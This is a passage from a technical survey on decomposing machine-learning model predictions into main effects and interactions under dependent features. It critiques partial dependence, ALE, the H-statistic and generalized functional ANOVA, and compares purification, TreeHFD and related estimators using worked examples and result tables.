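| $\{1,2,3\}$ | $x_3(x_1x_2+1)$ | $x_3(x_1x_2-1)$ | $x_3(x_1x_2-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/4)$ |

The constant and the components for $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ are zero in all three columns, and each column adds up to $x_1x_2x_3$.

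As in the earlier ALE decomposition of this product, each non-zero ALE component is $x_3$ times a component of $x_1x_2$.

Neither the proper PD-based method nor ALE produces a pair interaction that is really a main effect. The naive method also inflates the highest-order component, which must offset the two $-x_3$ terms. This component has a variance of 7, although the variance of $f$ is 4. Its variance is 3 under the proper PD-based method and 0.5 under ALE.

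### Where the stray term comes from

For this function, the difference of differences for a case $(X_1,X_2,X_3)$ works out as

$$(x_1-X_1)(x_3-X_3)X_2.$$

For each case, this is a real interaction because it depends on both $x_1$ and $x_3$. But when we expand it and average over the cases, every term vanishes except $-x_3\,\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=-x_3$. So an average of interactions taken from different reference points can depend on only one feature.

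The two partial dependence functions also treat the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently. $\mathrm{PD}_3$ averages over $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly, so it keeps their correlation, which produces the main effect of $x_3$. $\mathrm{PD}_{13}$ fixes $x_1$ and averages over the marginal distribution of $x_2$, which removes both the correlation and the main effect. The naive method therefore subtracts a main effect that $\mathrm{PD}_{13}$ does not contain.

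In general, the naive interaction of a pair equals the proper one plus two functions of one feature each. Apart from constants, the function of $x_l$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PD}_{jl}(X_j,x_l)]-\mathrm{PD}_l(x_l),$$

and the function of $x_j$ has the same form. The first term averages over $x_j$ separately from the remaining features, while $\mathrm{PD}_l$ averages over all of them together. The difference can only come from terms of $f$ that contain $x_l$, $x_j$ and at least one further feature that is dependent on $x_j$.

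Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that the naive and proper methods are equivalent when all features are independent. The two methods also agree, however strong the dependence, if the model has no interactions of more than two features. This includes every model with two features and sums of decision trees that are at most two splits deep. Agreement isn't guaranteed for deeper trees and neural networks fitted to correlated data.

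### The H-statistic

The naive components matter in practice because a popular measure of interaction strength uses them. Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced it in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, a paper about models built from many simple rules. They first center every partial dependence function at zero. The H-statistic for a pair is then

$$H_{jl}^2=\frac{\sum_i\big[\mathrm{PD}_{jl}(x_{ij},x_{il})-\mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij})-\mathrm{PD}_l(x_{il})\big]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jl}(x_{ij},x_{il})^2},$$

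where $i$ runs over the cases in the data. The bracket is the naive interaction. Friedman and Popescu interpret $H_{jl}^2$ as the fraction of the variance of $\mathrm{PD}_{jl}$ that the two single-feature functions do not capture. They define similar statistics for three features and for the interactions of one feature with all the others.

If two features do not interact in the model, the numerator is zero by P2, even if the features are dependent. The statistic is therefore a reasonable test for the presence of an interaction, but using it to measure the interaction's size is problematic.

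For the pair $\{1,3\}$ in the counterexample, the average of the squared bracket is $\mathbb{E}[X_3^2]=1$ and the denominator is 0, so the statistic is infinite. With real data the denominator would not be exactly zero, because the sample mean of $x_2$ differs slightly from 0. With 1,000 cases the difference is typically about 0.045, which makes the denominator about 0.002 per case. The statistic is then near 500, although it is meant to be a fraction.

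The version for three features has the same problem. Its numerator is the variance of the naive component for $\{1,2,3\}$, which is 7 if $U$ and $V$ are normal, and its denominator is the variance of $f$, which is 4, so the three-way interaction would account for 175 percent of the variance.

The ratio can exceed 1 even when the naive and proper methods agree. Take the ALE interaction of $x_1x_2$ for two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, and treat it as a model in its own right:

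$$f=x_1x_2-0.4(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

There are only two features, so the naive interaction is also the proper one, $x_1x_2-0.8$. Its variance is 1.64, while the variance of $f$ is 0.13, so $H_{12}^2$ is about 12.7. With independent features, the variances of the components add up to the variance of $f$, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1. Fumagalli and colleagues accordingly list the H-statistic among the measures that require independent features.

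Friedman and Popescu point out that a large $H_{jl}^2$ need not mean an influential interaction, since the denominator covers only the pair. To measure influence, they suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. That gives 0.25 for $\{1,3\}$ in the counterexample, which looks sensible, but the numerator is still the variance of $-x_3$. The unnormalized statistic, which leaves out the denominator, has the same problem.

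The numerator can also be zero when features interact. Friedman and Popescu define two features as interacting if the model's mixed derivative with respect to them is nonzero somewhere. By that definition, all three pairs interact in $x_1x_2x_3$, but the numerator for $\{1,2\}$ is zero. This happens because of averaging over $x_3$, not the naive subtraction, so PD-based proper and ALE have the same problem.

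Friedman and Popescu include two safeguards in the same paper. The first is for collinear data, where a fitted model can contain interactions that the true relationship lacks. For example, if the outcome depends nonlinearly on one feature, the model can approximate the curve with interactions between that feature and others strongly correlated with it. To discourage this, they favor splitting again on a feature already used on the same path when they grow a tree. The second safeguard is for sampling error. They simulate data from a model without interactions, refit the full model each time, and compare the observed statistic with the simulated values.

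Neither safeguard would remove the $-x_3$, which appears even when we know $f$ exactly and have unlimited data. Friedman and Popescu's artificial example has 5,000 cases and a strong interaction of three features, but it could not have revealed the $-x_3$ because they generated all 100 features independently.

### The same components under other names

Iwasawa and Matsumori write that, to their knowledge, no earlier paper had discussed the naive decomposition, although the H-statistic uses it implicitly. In fact *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* had already given it a full treatment, in a preprint of August 2022 and in conference proceedings of April 2023. Its central theorem gives the components as

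$$m_J(x_J)=\sum_{V\subseteq J}(-1)^{|J\setminus V|}\,\mathrm{PD}_V(x_V),$$

where $|J\setminus V|$ is the number of features in $J$ but not in $V$, and $\mathrm{PD}_\emptyset$ is the average prediction. For a pair this is $\mathrm{PD}_{jl}-\mathrm{PD}_j-\mathrm{PD}_l+\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Centering these components gives exactly the naive ones.

The "marginal" decomposition of Fumagalli and colleagues is also the same. It starts from the partial dependence on $x_J$ and subtracts the components for all smaller sets, including the constant, which gives the same alternating sum. For $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ with standardized features and a correlation of 0.3, both papers' formulas give a main effect of $x_1-0.6$ and an interaction of $2x_1x_2+0.6$. The naive method gives $x_1$ and $2x_1x_2-0.6$. The two papers' components are not centered, so they break P1, but only by constants. Iwasawa and Matsumori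 added the discovery that the method fails P4 and P5.

The 2022 preprint derives the components from a condition it calls the marginal identification. Choose any set $S$ of features and average over them jointly. The components that involve features in $S$ must then add up to zero:

$$\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}\mathbb{E}\big[m_T(X_{T\cap S},\,x_{T\setminus S})\big]=0.$$

The paper proves that exactly one decomposition satisfies this for every $S$. In classical functional ANOVA, each component averages to zero. Here only their sum has to, which allows the stray terms. In the counterexample, averaging over $x_1$ and $x_2$ turns the components for $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ into $-x_3$, $-x_3$ and $2x_3$, which are nonzero but add up to zero, as the condition requires.

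The condition makes the components for $J$ and all its subsets add up to $\mathrm{PD}_J$ exactly, so deleting every component that involves a feature is the same as averaging the model over that feature. The paper uses this to remove a protected attribute from a fitted model. In its simulation, men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Each weekly hour adds one unit to the salary, and being male adds another 20. The median gap between the predictions for men and women was 29.79, and refitting the model without sex as a feature did not change it, because sex could be inferred from the hours. Deleting the components that involve sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains. The justification for deleting them assumes that sex affects the hours and the salary, not the other way round.

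For this use, the stray terms are necessary. Suppose we want to remove $x_2$ from the product $x_1x_2x_3$. Averaging over $x_2$ gives zero. The naive components without $x_2$ are $x_3$ and $-x_3$, which also sum to zero. PD-based proper would leave $x_3$, which does not match the average.

Interventional SHAP values, which explain single predictions using the same averages as partial dependence, also depend on these terms. The paper shows that SHAP values divide each component equally among its features. In the counterexample, the value for $x_1$ is half of $-x_3$ plus a third of $x_3(x_1x_2+1)$, which equals $x_1x_2x_3/3-x_3/6$.

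If P6 also applied to dependent features, only the uncentered naive decomposition would satisfy it. So in general, no ID can add up to partial dependence for every set of features. The paper calls its identification the only one that corresponds to partial dependence plots. This is true for plots of all orders, but PD-based proper corresponds to single-feature plots just as well, since its main effects are those plots, centered.

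Reading the pair components as interactions requires more caution. The paper plots two-way and three-way components of a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals for the hour, the temperature and whether it is a working day. The model contains three-way interactions, and many of the features are correlated. Some of the two-way plots may therefore include part of a single feature's effect, and the plots alone do not show how large that part is.

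Fumagalli and colleagues write in an appendix that their recursive definition ensures the "orthogonality-like property" that Apley and Zhu proved for ALE. The counterexample refutes this for the marginal decomposition. Their construction is easy to confuse with Iwasawa and Matsumori's because both recursively subtract lower-order components, but Iwasawa and Matsumori subtract the components of the raw effect $\mathcal{L}_J(f)$, while Fumagalli and colleagues subtract those of $f$. Fumagalli and colleagues cover three decompositions, which fix the other features at a baseline or average over them marginally or conditionally. With dependent features, only the baseline version has the property in general.

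### What "minimal" means

*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* calls the marginal decomposition "unique and minimal", citing Fumagalli and colleagues together with Kuo and colleagues. "Minimal" comes from Kuo and colleagues and amounts to P2.

If the features in a set $Z$ have no joint effect in $f$, the definition requires the components for $Z$ and for every larger set that contains $Z$ to be zero. P2 already ensures this, because a term that leaves out a feature in $Z$ also leaves out a feature in every larger set.

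Since the naive method meets P2, the marginal decomposition is indeed minimal, with or without centering. The conditional decomposition is not, as the survival paper correctly notes. But the theorem of Kuo and colleagues does not prove the claim about the marginal one when features are dependent. Their construction removes each feature $x_j$ with a projection $P_j$, and the order of the projections must not matter. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) restates the result as a recursion:

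$$f_J=P_{\setminus J}(f)-\sum_{J'\subset J}f_{J'},$$

where $P_{\setminus J}$ applies the projections for all features outside $J$, one after another. This looks just like the recursion for the marginal decomposition, with $P_{\setminus J}(f)$ in place of $\mathrm{PD}_J$. The two are the same only if averaging over several features jointly gives the same result as averaging over them one at a time. For $x_1x_2x_3$ it does not. Averaging over $x_1$ gives zero, and averaging over $x_2$ afterwards still gives zero, but averaging over both together gives $x_3$.

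No choice of such projections can produce the marginal decomposition, because every decomposition built from them meets P4 and P5, and the marginal decomposition does not.

The projections do not require independent features, or even a distribution. They can, for example, fix each feature at a reference value. But if each $P_j$ averages over the distribution of $x_j$ alone, applying several of them treats the features as independent of one another. PD-based proper has suitable projections even for dependent features, but they are not plain averages. Its projection that removes $x_2$ turns $x_1x_2x_3$ into $x_3$, whereas averaging over $x_2$ would give zero.

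The appendix of *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* is a better source for the claim. A step in one of its proofs shows that a term of $f$ contributes nothing to the component for $J$ unless the term contains all the features in $J$. This is minimality, and the proof does not assume independence. A marginal decomposition therefore does not show an interaction between features that have none. But minimality does not limit what a component can contain when its features do interact, so $-x_3$ can appear as the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$.

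## Does functional ANOVA isolate interactions when features are dependent?

For independent features, classical functional ANOVA finds each component by averaging, and the components are uncorrelated. When features are dependent, the same averaging no longer gives uncorrelated components, so there are two ways to extend the method. One keeps the averaging, and the other, generalized functional ANOVA, keeps some of the zero correlations. Generalized functional ANOVA is an interaction decomposition (ID) and the averaging extension is not, although Iwasawa and Matsumori conclude that neither is.

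### Keeping the averaging recipe

The first extension is conditional averaging, which violated P2, P4 and P5 in the earlier example with two features equal to $\pm1$. Iwasawa and Matsumori test it on $f=x_1+x_2$ with $X_1=U$ and $X_2=U+V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent and standard normal. When $X_1=x_1$, the average of $X_2$ is $x_1$, so conditional averaging gives a main effect of $2x_1$ for the first feature instead of $x_1$.

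The other components are wrong too. The average of $X_1$ given $X_2=x_2$ is $x_2/2$, so the main effect of $x_2$ is $1.5x_2$, and the interaction is

$$f_{12}=x_1+x_2-2x_1-1.5x_2=-x_1-0.5x_2.$$

This supposed interaction has a variance of 2.5, half the variance of $f$, although $f$ is additive.

The effects that conditional averaging gives to irrelevant features can be large. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* works out the formulas for

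$$f=\sin(2\pi x_1)+x_1x_2+x_3x_4,$$

with six standard normal features and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Conditional averaging gives $x_3$ a main effect of about $0.75(x_3^2-1)$. It gives $x_5$, which $f$ ignores, about $0.5(x_5^2-1)$, a curve two thirds as tall.

Iwasawa and Matsumori take their definition from Efron and Stein (1981), who assumed independent features. The definition was therefore never meant for dependent features, where it fails to isolate interactions.

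### Keeping the zero correlations

Giles Hooker proposed generalized functional ANOVA in 2007, building on work by Charles Stone from 1994. Its condition is hierarchical orthogonality: a component must be uncorrelated with every function of a proper subset of its features, so it averages zero among cases with given values of any such subset. For an interaction of two features this means

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12}\mid X_1=x_1]=0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[f_{12}\mid X_2=x_2]=0.$$

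To see how this differs from the first extension, average $f=f_\emptyset+f_1+f_2+f_{12}$ over the cases with $X_1=x_1$. The interaction drops out, and

$$f_1(x_1)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_1=x_1]-f_\emptyset-\mathbb{E}[f_2(X_2)\mid X_1=x_1].$$

The last term removes what $x_2$ contributes to the average through its dependence on $x_1$. Conditional averaging leaves this term out. For $x_1+x_2$ in the example above, the term is $x_1$, so the main effect is $2x_1-x_1=x_1$. But $f_1$ and $f_2$ depend on each other, so we have to solve for both together.

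### The disputed claim about additive functions

Iwasawa and Matsumori write that generalized functional ANOVA does not guarantee additive recovery either. They give no example but cite Apley and Zhu, who also discuss $x_1+x_2$ with correlated features. Apley and Zhu say that a functional ANOVA "that gives uncorrelated main effects" cannot return $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is true because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated.

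Hierarchical orthogonality, however, does not require uncorrelated main effects. It requires a component to be orthogonal only to functions of some of its own features, and neither $\{1\}$ nor $\{2\}$ contains the other. Bastian and Rabitz state that $f_{12}$ must be uncorrelated with $f_1$ and $f_2$, but that $f_1$ and $f_2$ may be correlated with each other, and $f_{12}$ may be correlated with $f_3$. For $x_1+x_2$, using the centered features as main effects and setting the interaction to zero satisfies every condition, so this is the decomposition if the decomposition is unique.

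Apley and Zhu correctly describe Hooker's components as uncorrelated only when one feature set contains the other. But later in the same section they encourage the misreading when they say that one can force functional ANOVA to give the correct main effects by pretending that the features are independent. This wrongly implies that functional ANOVA needs that assumption, when Hooker's version gives the correct main effects without it.

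Iwasawa and Matsumori also say they cannot simply compare the generalized version with their own framework, because the generalized version starts from uniformly distributed features and adds weights. But if the weights are the joint density of the features, the weighted integrals are averages over the data distribution, so the six requirements apply directly.

### Why the generalized version meets all six requirements

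Suppose that every function with finite variance has exactly one decomposition with hierarchically orthogonal components, and that the same is true if we keep only some of the features. The operator $\mathcal{H}_J$ returns the component for $J$. It is linear, because adding the components of two functions gives components that satisfy the conditions for their sum. The requirements then follow:

- **P1.** Every component other than the constant is uncorrelated with constants in the sense above, so it has mean zero. The constant is therefore the mean of the function.
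- **P4 and P5.** Take a component $g_J$ as a function in its own right. Putting $g_J$ in place $J$ and zero everywhere else satisfies the conditions, so by uniqueness this is its decomposition.
- **P3.** Let $g$ depend only on $x_J$. Decompose it using only the features in $J$, and set all other components to zero. The result satisfies the conditions for the full set of features, so it is the decomposition of $g$.
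- **P2.** This follows from P3 and P5, as for any method.
- **P6.** When the features are independent, the classical components average zero over each of their own features. They are hierarchically orthogonal, so the two versions coincide, and the classical version agrees with partial dependence.

Generalized functional ANOVA is therefore an ID wherever the decomposition exists and is unique. The only adjustment is that its operators act on functions with finite variance, rather than the bounded functions Iwasawa and Matsumori work with, and determine the components up to events of probability zero.

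Generalized functional ANOVA also avoids the error of PD-based naive, which gave the pair $\{1,3\}$ the interaction $-x_3$ in the counterexample $x_1x_2x_3$. If $U$, $V$ and $W$ are normal, it gives the pair the interaction $\tfrac23x_3(x_1^2-1)$, which depends on both features. Its three-feature component has a variance of one third, less than under ALE or PD-based proper. No ID gives this component a smaller variance, because IDs differ in it only by functions of fewer features, and here it is uncorrelated with all such functions.

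### When is the decomposition unique?

Both Ferrere and colleagues and the TreeHFD paper assume that the features lie in a box and that their joint density $p$ stays between two positive constants there:

$$0<c_1\le p(x)\le c_2.$$

Both attribute the existence and uniqueness theorem for this setting to Stone and Hooker. According to the TreeHFD paper, Chastaing and colleagues (2012) and Idrissi and colleagues (2025) extended the result to features with unbounded ranges. Ferrere and colleagues describe the conditions in those two works as mild requirements that the joint distribution not be degenerate. If the density condition holds for the full set of features, it also holds for any subset, and the argument for P3 relies on this.

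The lower bound requires every combination of feature values to be possible. If one feature is the month and another the season, the condition fails because January never occurs in summer. Any function of the season is then also a function of the month, so nothing determines which main effect should contain it. ALE and partial dependence can still separate the two features because they change one and hold the other fixed, whereas generalized functional ANOVA uses only the values of $f$ where there are data.

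Even when the condition holds and the components are unique in theory, they may be hard to estimate well from a sample. For example, two normal features with correlation 0.8, cut off at ten standard deviations, satisfy the condition, although the density in the emptiest corners is $e^{-500}$ times its peak.

### The product of two correlated features

For the product $x_1x_2$ of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, this method gave the coefficient $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$. To derive it, we try main effects of $a(x_1^2-1)$ and $a(x_2^2-1)$, by symmetry. The constant is $\rho$, and the interaction is the rest:

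$$f_{12}=x_1x_2-\rho-a(x_1^2-1)-a(x_2^2-1).$$

Among cases with $X_1=x_1$, the average of $x_1X_2$ is $\rho x_1^2$, and the average of $X_2^2-1$ is $\rho^2(x_1^2-1)$. The average of the interaction is therefore

$$(\rho-a-a\rho^2)(x_1^2-1),$$

which is zero for every $x_1$ only if

$$a=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

The TreeHFD paper prints the same formula. At $\rho=0.5$, $a$ is 0.4.

The density of normal features has no positive lower bound, but with two features we can check uniqueness directly. Subtracting one valid decomposition from another gives a constant, two main effects and an interaction that add up to zero. The interaction is uncorrelated with the other parts, so it must be zero. The main effect of $x_1$ then equals a function of $x_2$ for all combinations of values, so both main effects are constant. Since they have mean zero, they must be zero, and so must the constant term.

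The variance of the product at $\rho=0.5$ is 1.25. The interaction accounts for 0.45 of it, or 36 percent, and this share involves no covariances because the interaction is uncorrelated with both main effects. Each main effect has a variance of 0.32, and their covariance adds another 0.16. Bastian and Rabitz describe indices that separate these contributions, giving each main effect a "structural" share of 25.6 percent from its own variance and a "correlative" share of 6.4 percent from its covariance with the other.

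With more than two features, an interaction can also have a correlative share, since it may be correlated with features outside it.

### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition for models that already consist of tables, such as small trees added together. Their algorithm, purification, moves effects from interactions into main effects without changing any prediction. For a pair, it works as follows:

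1. Compute the weighted average of each row of the interaction table. Subtract it from the row and add it to the main effect of the row's feature.
2. Do the same for each column.
3. Repeat until all row and column averages are zero.

With more features, the algorithm starts with the highest-order tables and works down to the constant. It fits in under 100 lines of Python.

The product example shows why the steps must be repeated. At $\rho=0.5$, the first step gives $x_1$ a main effect of $0.5(x_1^2-1)$, the same as conditional averaging. The second gives $x_2$ a main effect of $0.375(x_2^2-1)$, which is smaller because the first step already assigned part of the shared effect to $x_1$. The next two steps change the coefficients to 0.406 for $x_1$ and 0.398 for $x_2$, and both approach 0.4 as the steps continue.

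When features are strongly dependent, the amount still to be moved can shrink more slowly than Lengerich and colleagues claim. They state a theorem that it at least halves at each step, whatever the weights. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $\pm1$ equally often, with correlation 0.8, and start from the interaction table $x_1-0.8x_2$. Its column averages are zero and its row averages are $0.36x_1$. Removing the row averages creates column averages of $-0.288x_2$, so 80 percent of the amount remains, and the same happens at each further step. Reducing the amount to a thousandth of its initial size takes 31 steps, while the theorem implies that 10 are enough.

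Each step takes little computation, so slow convergence does little practical harm. In the paper's tests, almost all the change happened in the first iteration, but they used uniform or random weights, without the strong dependence that slows the algorithm.

The choice of weights matters more. Lengerich and colleagues compare uniform weights, the number of training cases in each cell, and a mixture of the two. Uniform weights treat the features as independent, so combinations that never occur count as much as common ones, which brings back the extrapolation problem. Case counts avoid this but leave empty cells undetermined. The mixture gives every cell a positive weight.

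Their experiments show that an unpurified interaction can mislead. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which came from the high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco. In models of COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, many unpurified main effects had the opposite sign from those in other models. After purification, the models agreed much more closely, and the choice of weights changed the size of the main effects but not their signs.

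They also reinterpret a 2016 study by Wright and colleagues, which suggested that random forests are poor at finding interactions between genetic variants. The study simulated data from formulas such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with yes/no features. After purification with uniform weights, both formulas have equally strong interactions, but the second has main effects three times as strong. The forests favored some interactions over others because their features had stronger main effects, not because the interactions themselves were stronger.

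### TreeHFD

Purification requires weights for every table, and a deep tree produces tables with many features. TreeHFD, a 2025 algorithm for tree ensembles, avoids estimating a distribution by handling one tree at a time. It forms a grid from the values at which the tree splits each feature, then uses least squares to choose a number for each cell of each component. The components should add up to the tree's predictions for the data, and each interaction should average zero along every row and column of the grid.

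By default, TreeHFD includes interactions between at most two features and considers only sets of features that occur together on a path in a tree. The computation grows in proportion to the number of cases but can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees. When a grid cell contains no data, TreeHFD uses the value from the neighboring cell with the most cases. ALE has to substitute values in much the same way.

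The TreeHFD paper tests the algorithm on the six-feature function given earlier, with noise added. It fits XGBoost with 100 trees, or a random forest, to 5,000 cases and compares the estimated components with the exact ones. The comparison includes TreeSHAP, a popular program that explains individual predictions of tree models and can also compute interactions between pairs of features. The table shows the mean squared errors next to the variance of each exact component.

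| Component | Exact variance | TreeHFD, XGBoost | TreeHFD, random forest | TreeSHAP, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| $x_2$ | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| $x_3$ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| $x_5$ (irrelevant) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| $x_3,x_4$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

With XGBoost, the TreeHFD error for each interaction is about 9 percent of that interaction's variance. The random forest does worse on $x_3x_4$, probably because its trees split on one feature at a time, which makes a product hard to learn. TreeHFD's total error falls from 1.94 with 100 cases to 0.14 with 10,000. TreeSHAP's error stays near 1.2 from 1,000 cases onward, as expected, because it was not designed to estimate this decomposition.

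On nine real data sets, the TreeHFD components left between 0.1 and 3 percent of the variance in the model's predictions unexplained. The correlation between an interaction and its own main effects never exceeded 0.07 under TreeHFD, but reached 0.9 under TreeSHAP. In the California housing model, the interaction between latitude and longitude accounted for 4 percent of the variance under TreeHFD and 16 percent under TreeSHAP.

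However, TreeHFD only approximates generalized functional ANOVA. It makes averages zero over the cells of each tree's grid, not at every feature value. Two ensembles with identical predictions but different trees can therefore get slightly different components, so TreeHFD is not strictly the operator on functions that the six requirements assume. The paper proves that the leftover correlations are small if the density varies little within cells. Its proof of convergence requires interactions up to the full depth of the trees, but the experiments include only pairwise interactions and use trees of depth six.

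### A version for neural networks and other models

The 2026 method of Ferrere and colleagues requires nothing from a model except its predictions for the cases in the data. It uses their explicit description of pure interactions as products of polynomials divided by the joint density of the features involved. The method rescales each feature to lie between $-1$ and 1, estimates the densities of single features and pairs, and uses these densities to build the functions. It then fits a weighted sum of the functions to the model's predictions by least squares, keeping only the terms that improve the fit enough.

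The table gives the results for neural networks. "Reproduced" is the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the components reproduce. The next column shows the largest correlation between a sizable interaction and one of its main effects. This correlation should be zero.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Highest order | Reproduced | Largest correlation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
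| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 8 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 5.7 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | 1 | 0.88 | – | 0.1 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 1 | 0.94 | – | 0.6 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 2 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | 1 | 0.89 | – | 3.5 |

The method is fast, but these results provide little evidence about whether it isolates interactions, since three of the six decompositions contain only main effects. The missing 1 to 12 percent could be higher-order interactions or estimation error. Ferrere and colleagues present the estimator as a proof of concept and leave its statistical accuracy to later work. They argue that an explanation need not reproduce the last few percent. That may be acceptable for a summary, but an analyst could be looking for an interaction of that size.

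### Do the objections about cost and density estimation still hold?

Apley and Zhu gave three practical reasons to prefer ALE to Hooker's method. First, Hooker's method needs an estimate of the joint density of all features. Second, it must compute all components at once by solving a complex system of equations. Third, the faster versions available at the time restricted the components to polynomials or splines.

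The first objection is now much weaker. Whether a pair interaction is hierarchically orthogonal depends only on the joint distribution of those two features. A decomposition that stops at pairs therefore needs at most the densities of single features and pairs, and eight features have only 28 pairs. TreeHFD uses counts of cases instead of these densities. Estimating the joint density of many features is still difficult, but only interactions among that many features require it, and people seldom plot those.

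Computation is no longer a general obstacle either. TreeHFD took less than a minute for the 5,000 cases and 100 trees in the simulation. Computation can still be an obstacle for a model with many features that is not a tree ensemble. With polynomials up to degree 10, the method of Ferrere and colleagues would need 324,811 coefficients to cover all pairs of the 81 features in the superconductor data, which has 21,263 cases. ALE can estimate the effect of any one pair with four predictions per case, however many other features there are. The method of Ferrere and colleagues is also still limited to polynomials. TreeHFD avoids this limit but works only for trees.

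Because the components must be computed together, leaving higher orders out of the fit can distort the lower-order components. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and take the values $\pm1$ with equal probability, and let $x_3$ equal $x_1x_2$ in 90 percent of cases and $-x_1x_2$ in the rest. The full decomposition of $f=x_1x_2$ contains only the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the best fit that uses only main effects is $0.8x_3$, which explains 64 percent of the variance of $f$ with a feature that $f$ does not use. This violates P2.

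A fit restricted to pairs can go wrong in the same way if the model contains interactions of three features. The TreeHFD paper reports a similar effect in explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from small trees with selected pair interactions. When features are dependent, these models can include a component for a feature that the true function does not use. ALE avoids this problem because it computes each component separately.

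## Are these the right requirements?

ALE, PD-based proper and generalized functional ANOVA all meet the six requirements, yet they can give different main effects for the same model. Other authors instead want main effects that don't depend on the correlation between features, that stay the same across populations, or that explain as much of the model as possible. Some of these demands help to choose among the three methods, and others rule out all three.

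### Should correlation change a main effect?

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, examines a linear model with an interaction,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=200+x_1-0.5x_2+0.1x_1x_2.$$

The features are normal, with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. For any fixed $x_1$, the prediction is a straight line in $x_2$ with slope $-0.5+0.1x_1$. Partial dependence averages these lines, so its slope is 0.5 whatever the correlation. The ALE slope is $-0.5+0.1\,\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]$, which varies with $x_2$ if the features are correlated:

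| Slope for $x_2$ | at $x_2=40$ | at $x_2=50$ | at $x_2=60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, any correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ALE, correlation $-0.9$ | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ALE, correlation $0.9$ | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The ALE curve bends upward at one correlation and downward at the other, although $f$ has no curvature in $x_2$. A reader could easily mistake the bend for a nonlinear effect of $x_2$. The M plot contains the same quadratic term at twice the size, and Grömping concludes that ALE does to local changes what the M plot does to predictions. The ALE interaction plot lacks the part of the interaction that went into the main effects, and Grömping therefore calls ALE plots "defective".

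Grömping reports that Apley and Zhu defend their method by arguing that nobody should expect an interaction with a correlated feature to be absent from the main effect. Grömping answers that one could excuse the M plot with the same argument.

That comparison goes too far, because only the M plot breaks P2. If we delete the interaction term, the ALE slope for $x_2$ is $-0.5$, which is correct. At a correlation of 0.9, the M plot's slope is $-0.14$, because $x_1$ rises with $x_2$. The bend in the ALE curve also reflects a real effect. Among cases with $x_2=60$ and a correlation of 0.9, the average $x_1$ is 13.6, and at that value one more unit of $x_2$ raises the prediction by 0.86. The partial dependence slope of 0.5 applies to cases with $x_1=10$, four standard deviations below that average.

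P1 to P6 allow both answers. If main effects must not depend on the correlation between a feature and the others, PD-based proper is the natural choice, since its main effects are the centered partial dependence curves. But these curves can still depend on correlations among the other features, as they do for $x_1x_2x_3$. The ID that averages over the other features as if they were independent of one another removes that dependence too, but it extrapolates even more.

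Grömping's own simulations show how much extrapolation can matter. Two random forests, fitted to 2,000 cases from this model with a correlation of $-0.9$, both explained 95.3 percent of the variance in the training data. On a grid across the full range of both features, however, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified linear model. The worse forest's partial dependence curve was almost flat, while its ALE curve rose at roughly the true rate in the middle of the range and fell slightly at the ends. Grömping accepts that partial dependence has this problem but doubts that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

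As a remedy, Grömping proposes splitting the data by a correlated feature and drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each part, only over the values that occur there. In data on 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. A random forest predicts fewer miles per gallon as displacement increases, but the curve falls steeply for the fifth of cars with the least horsepower and is almost flat for the fifth with the most. A single main effect doesn't show this difference under any of the methods.

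Grömping also describes a fast way to approximate partial dependence, by shuffling the column of $x_j$ and then computing its ALE curve. Shuffling makes $x_j$ independent of the other features, so the ALE and partial dependence main effects agree.

### Should components stay the same across populations?

Suppose two hospitals have different death rates. Either their patients differ, or similar patients fare differently in each. Economists separate these causes with the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which assumes a linear relationship between features and outcome. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) try to extend it to nonlinear models using functional decompositions.

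They decompose each population's model using that population's own distribution of features. For each component, they average the two models' versions over the first population and take the difference. This difference is meant to measure the part of the outcome gap that comes from a changed relationship between the component's features and the outcome. If the two models are the same function, every difference should be zero.

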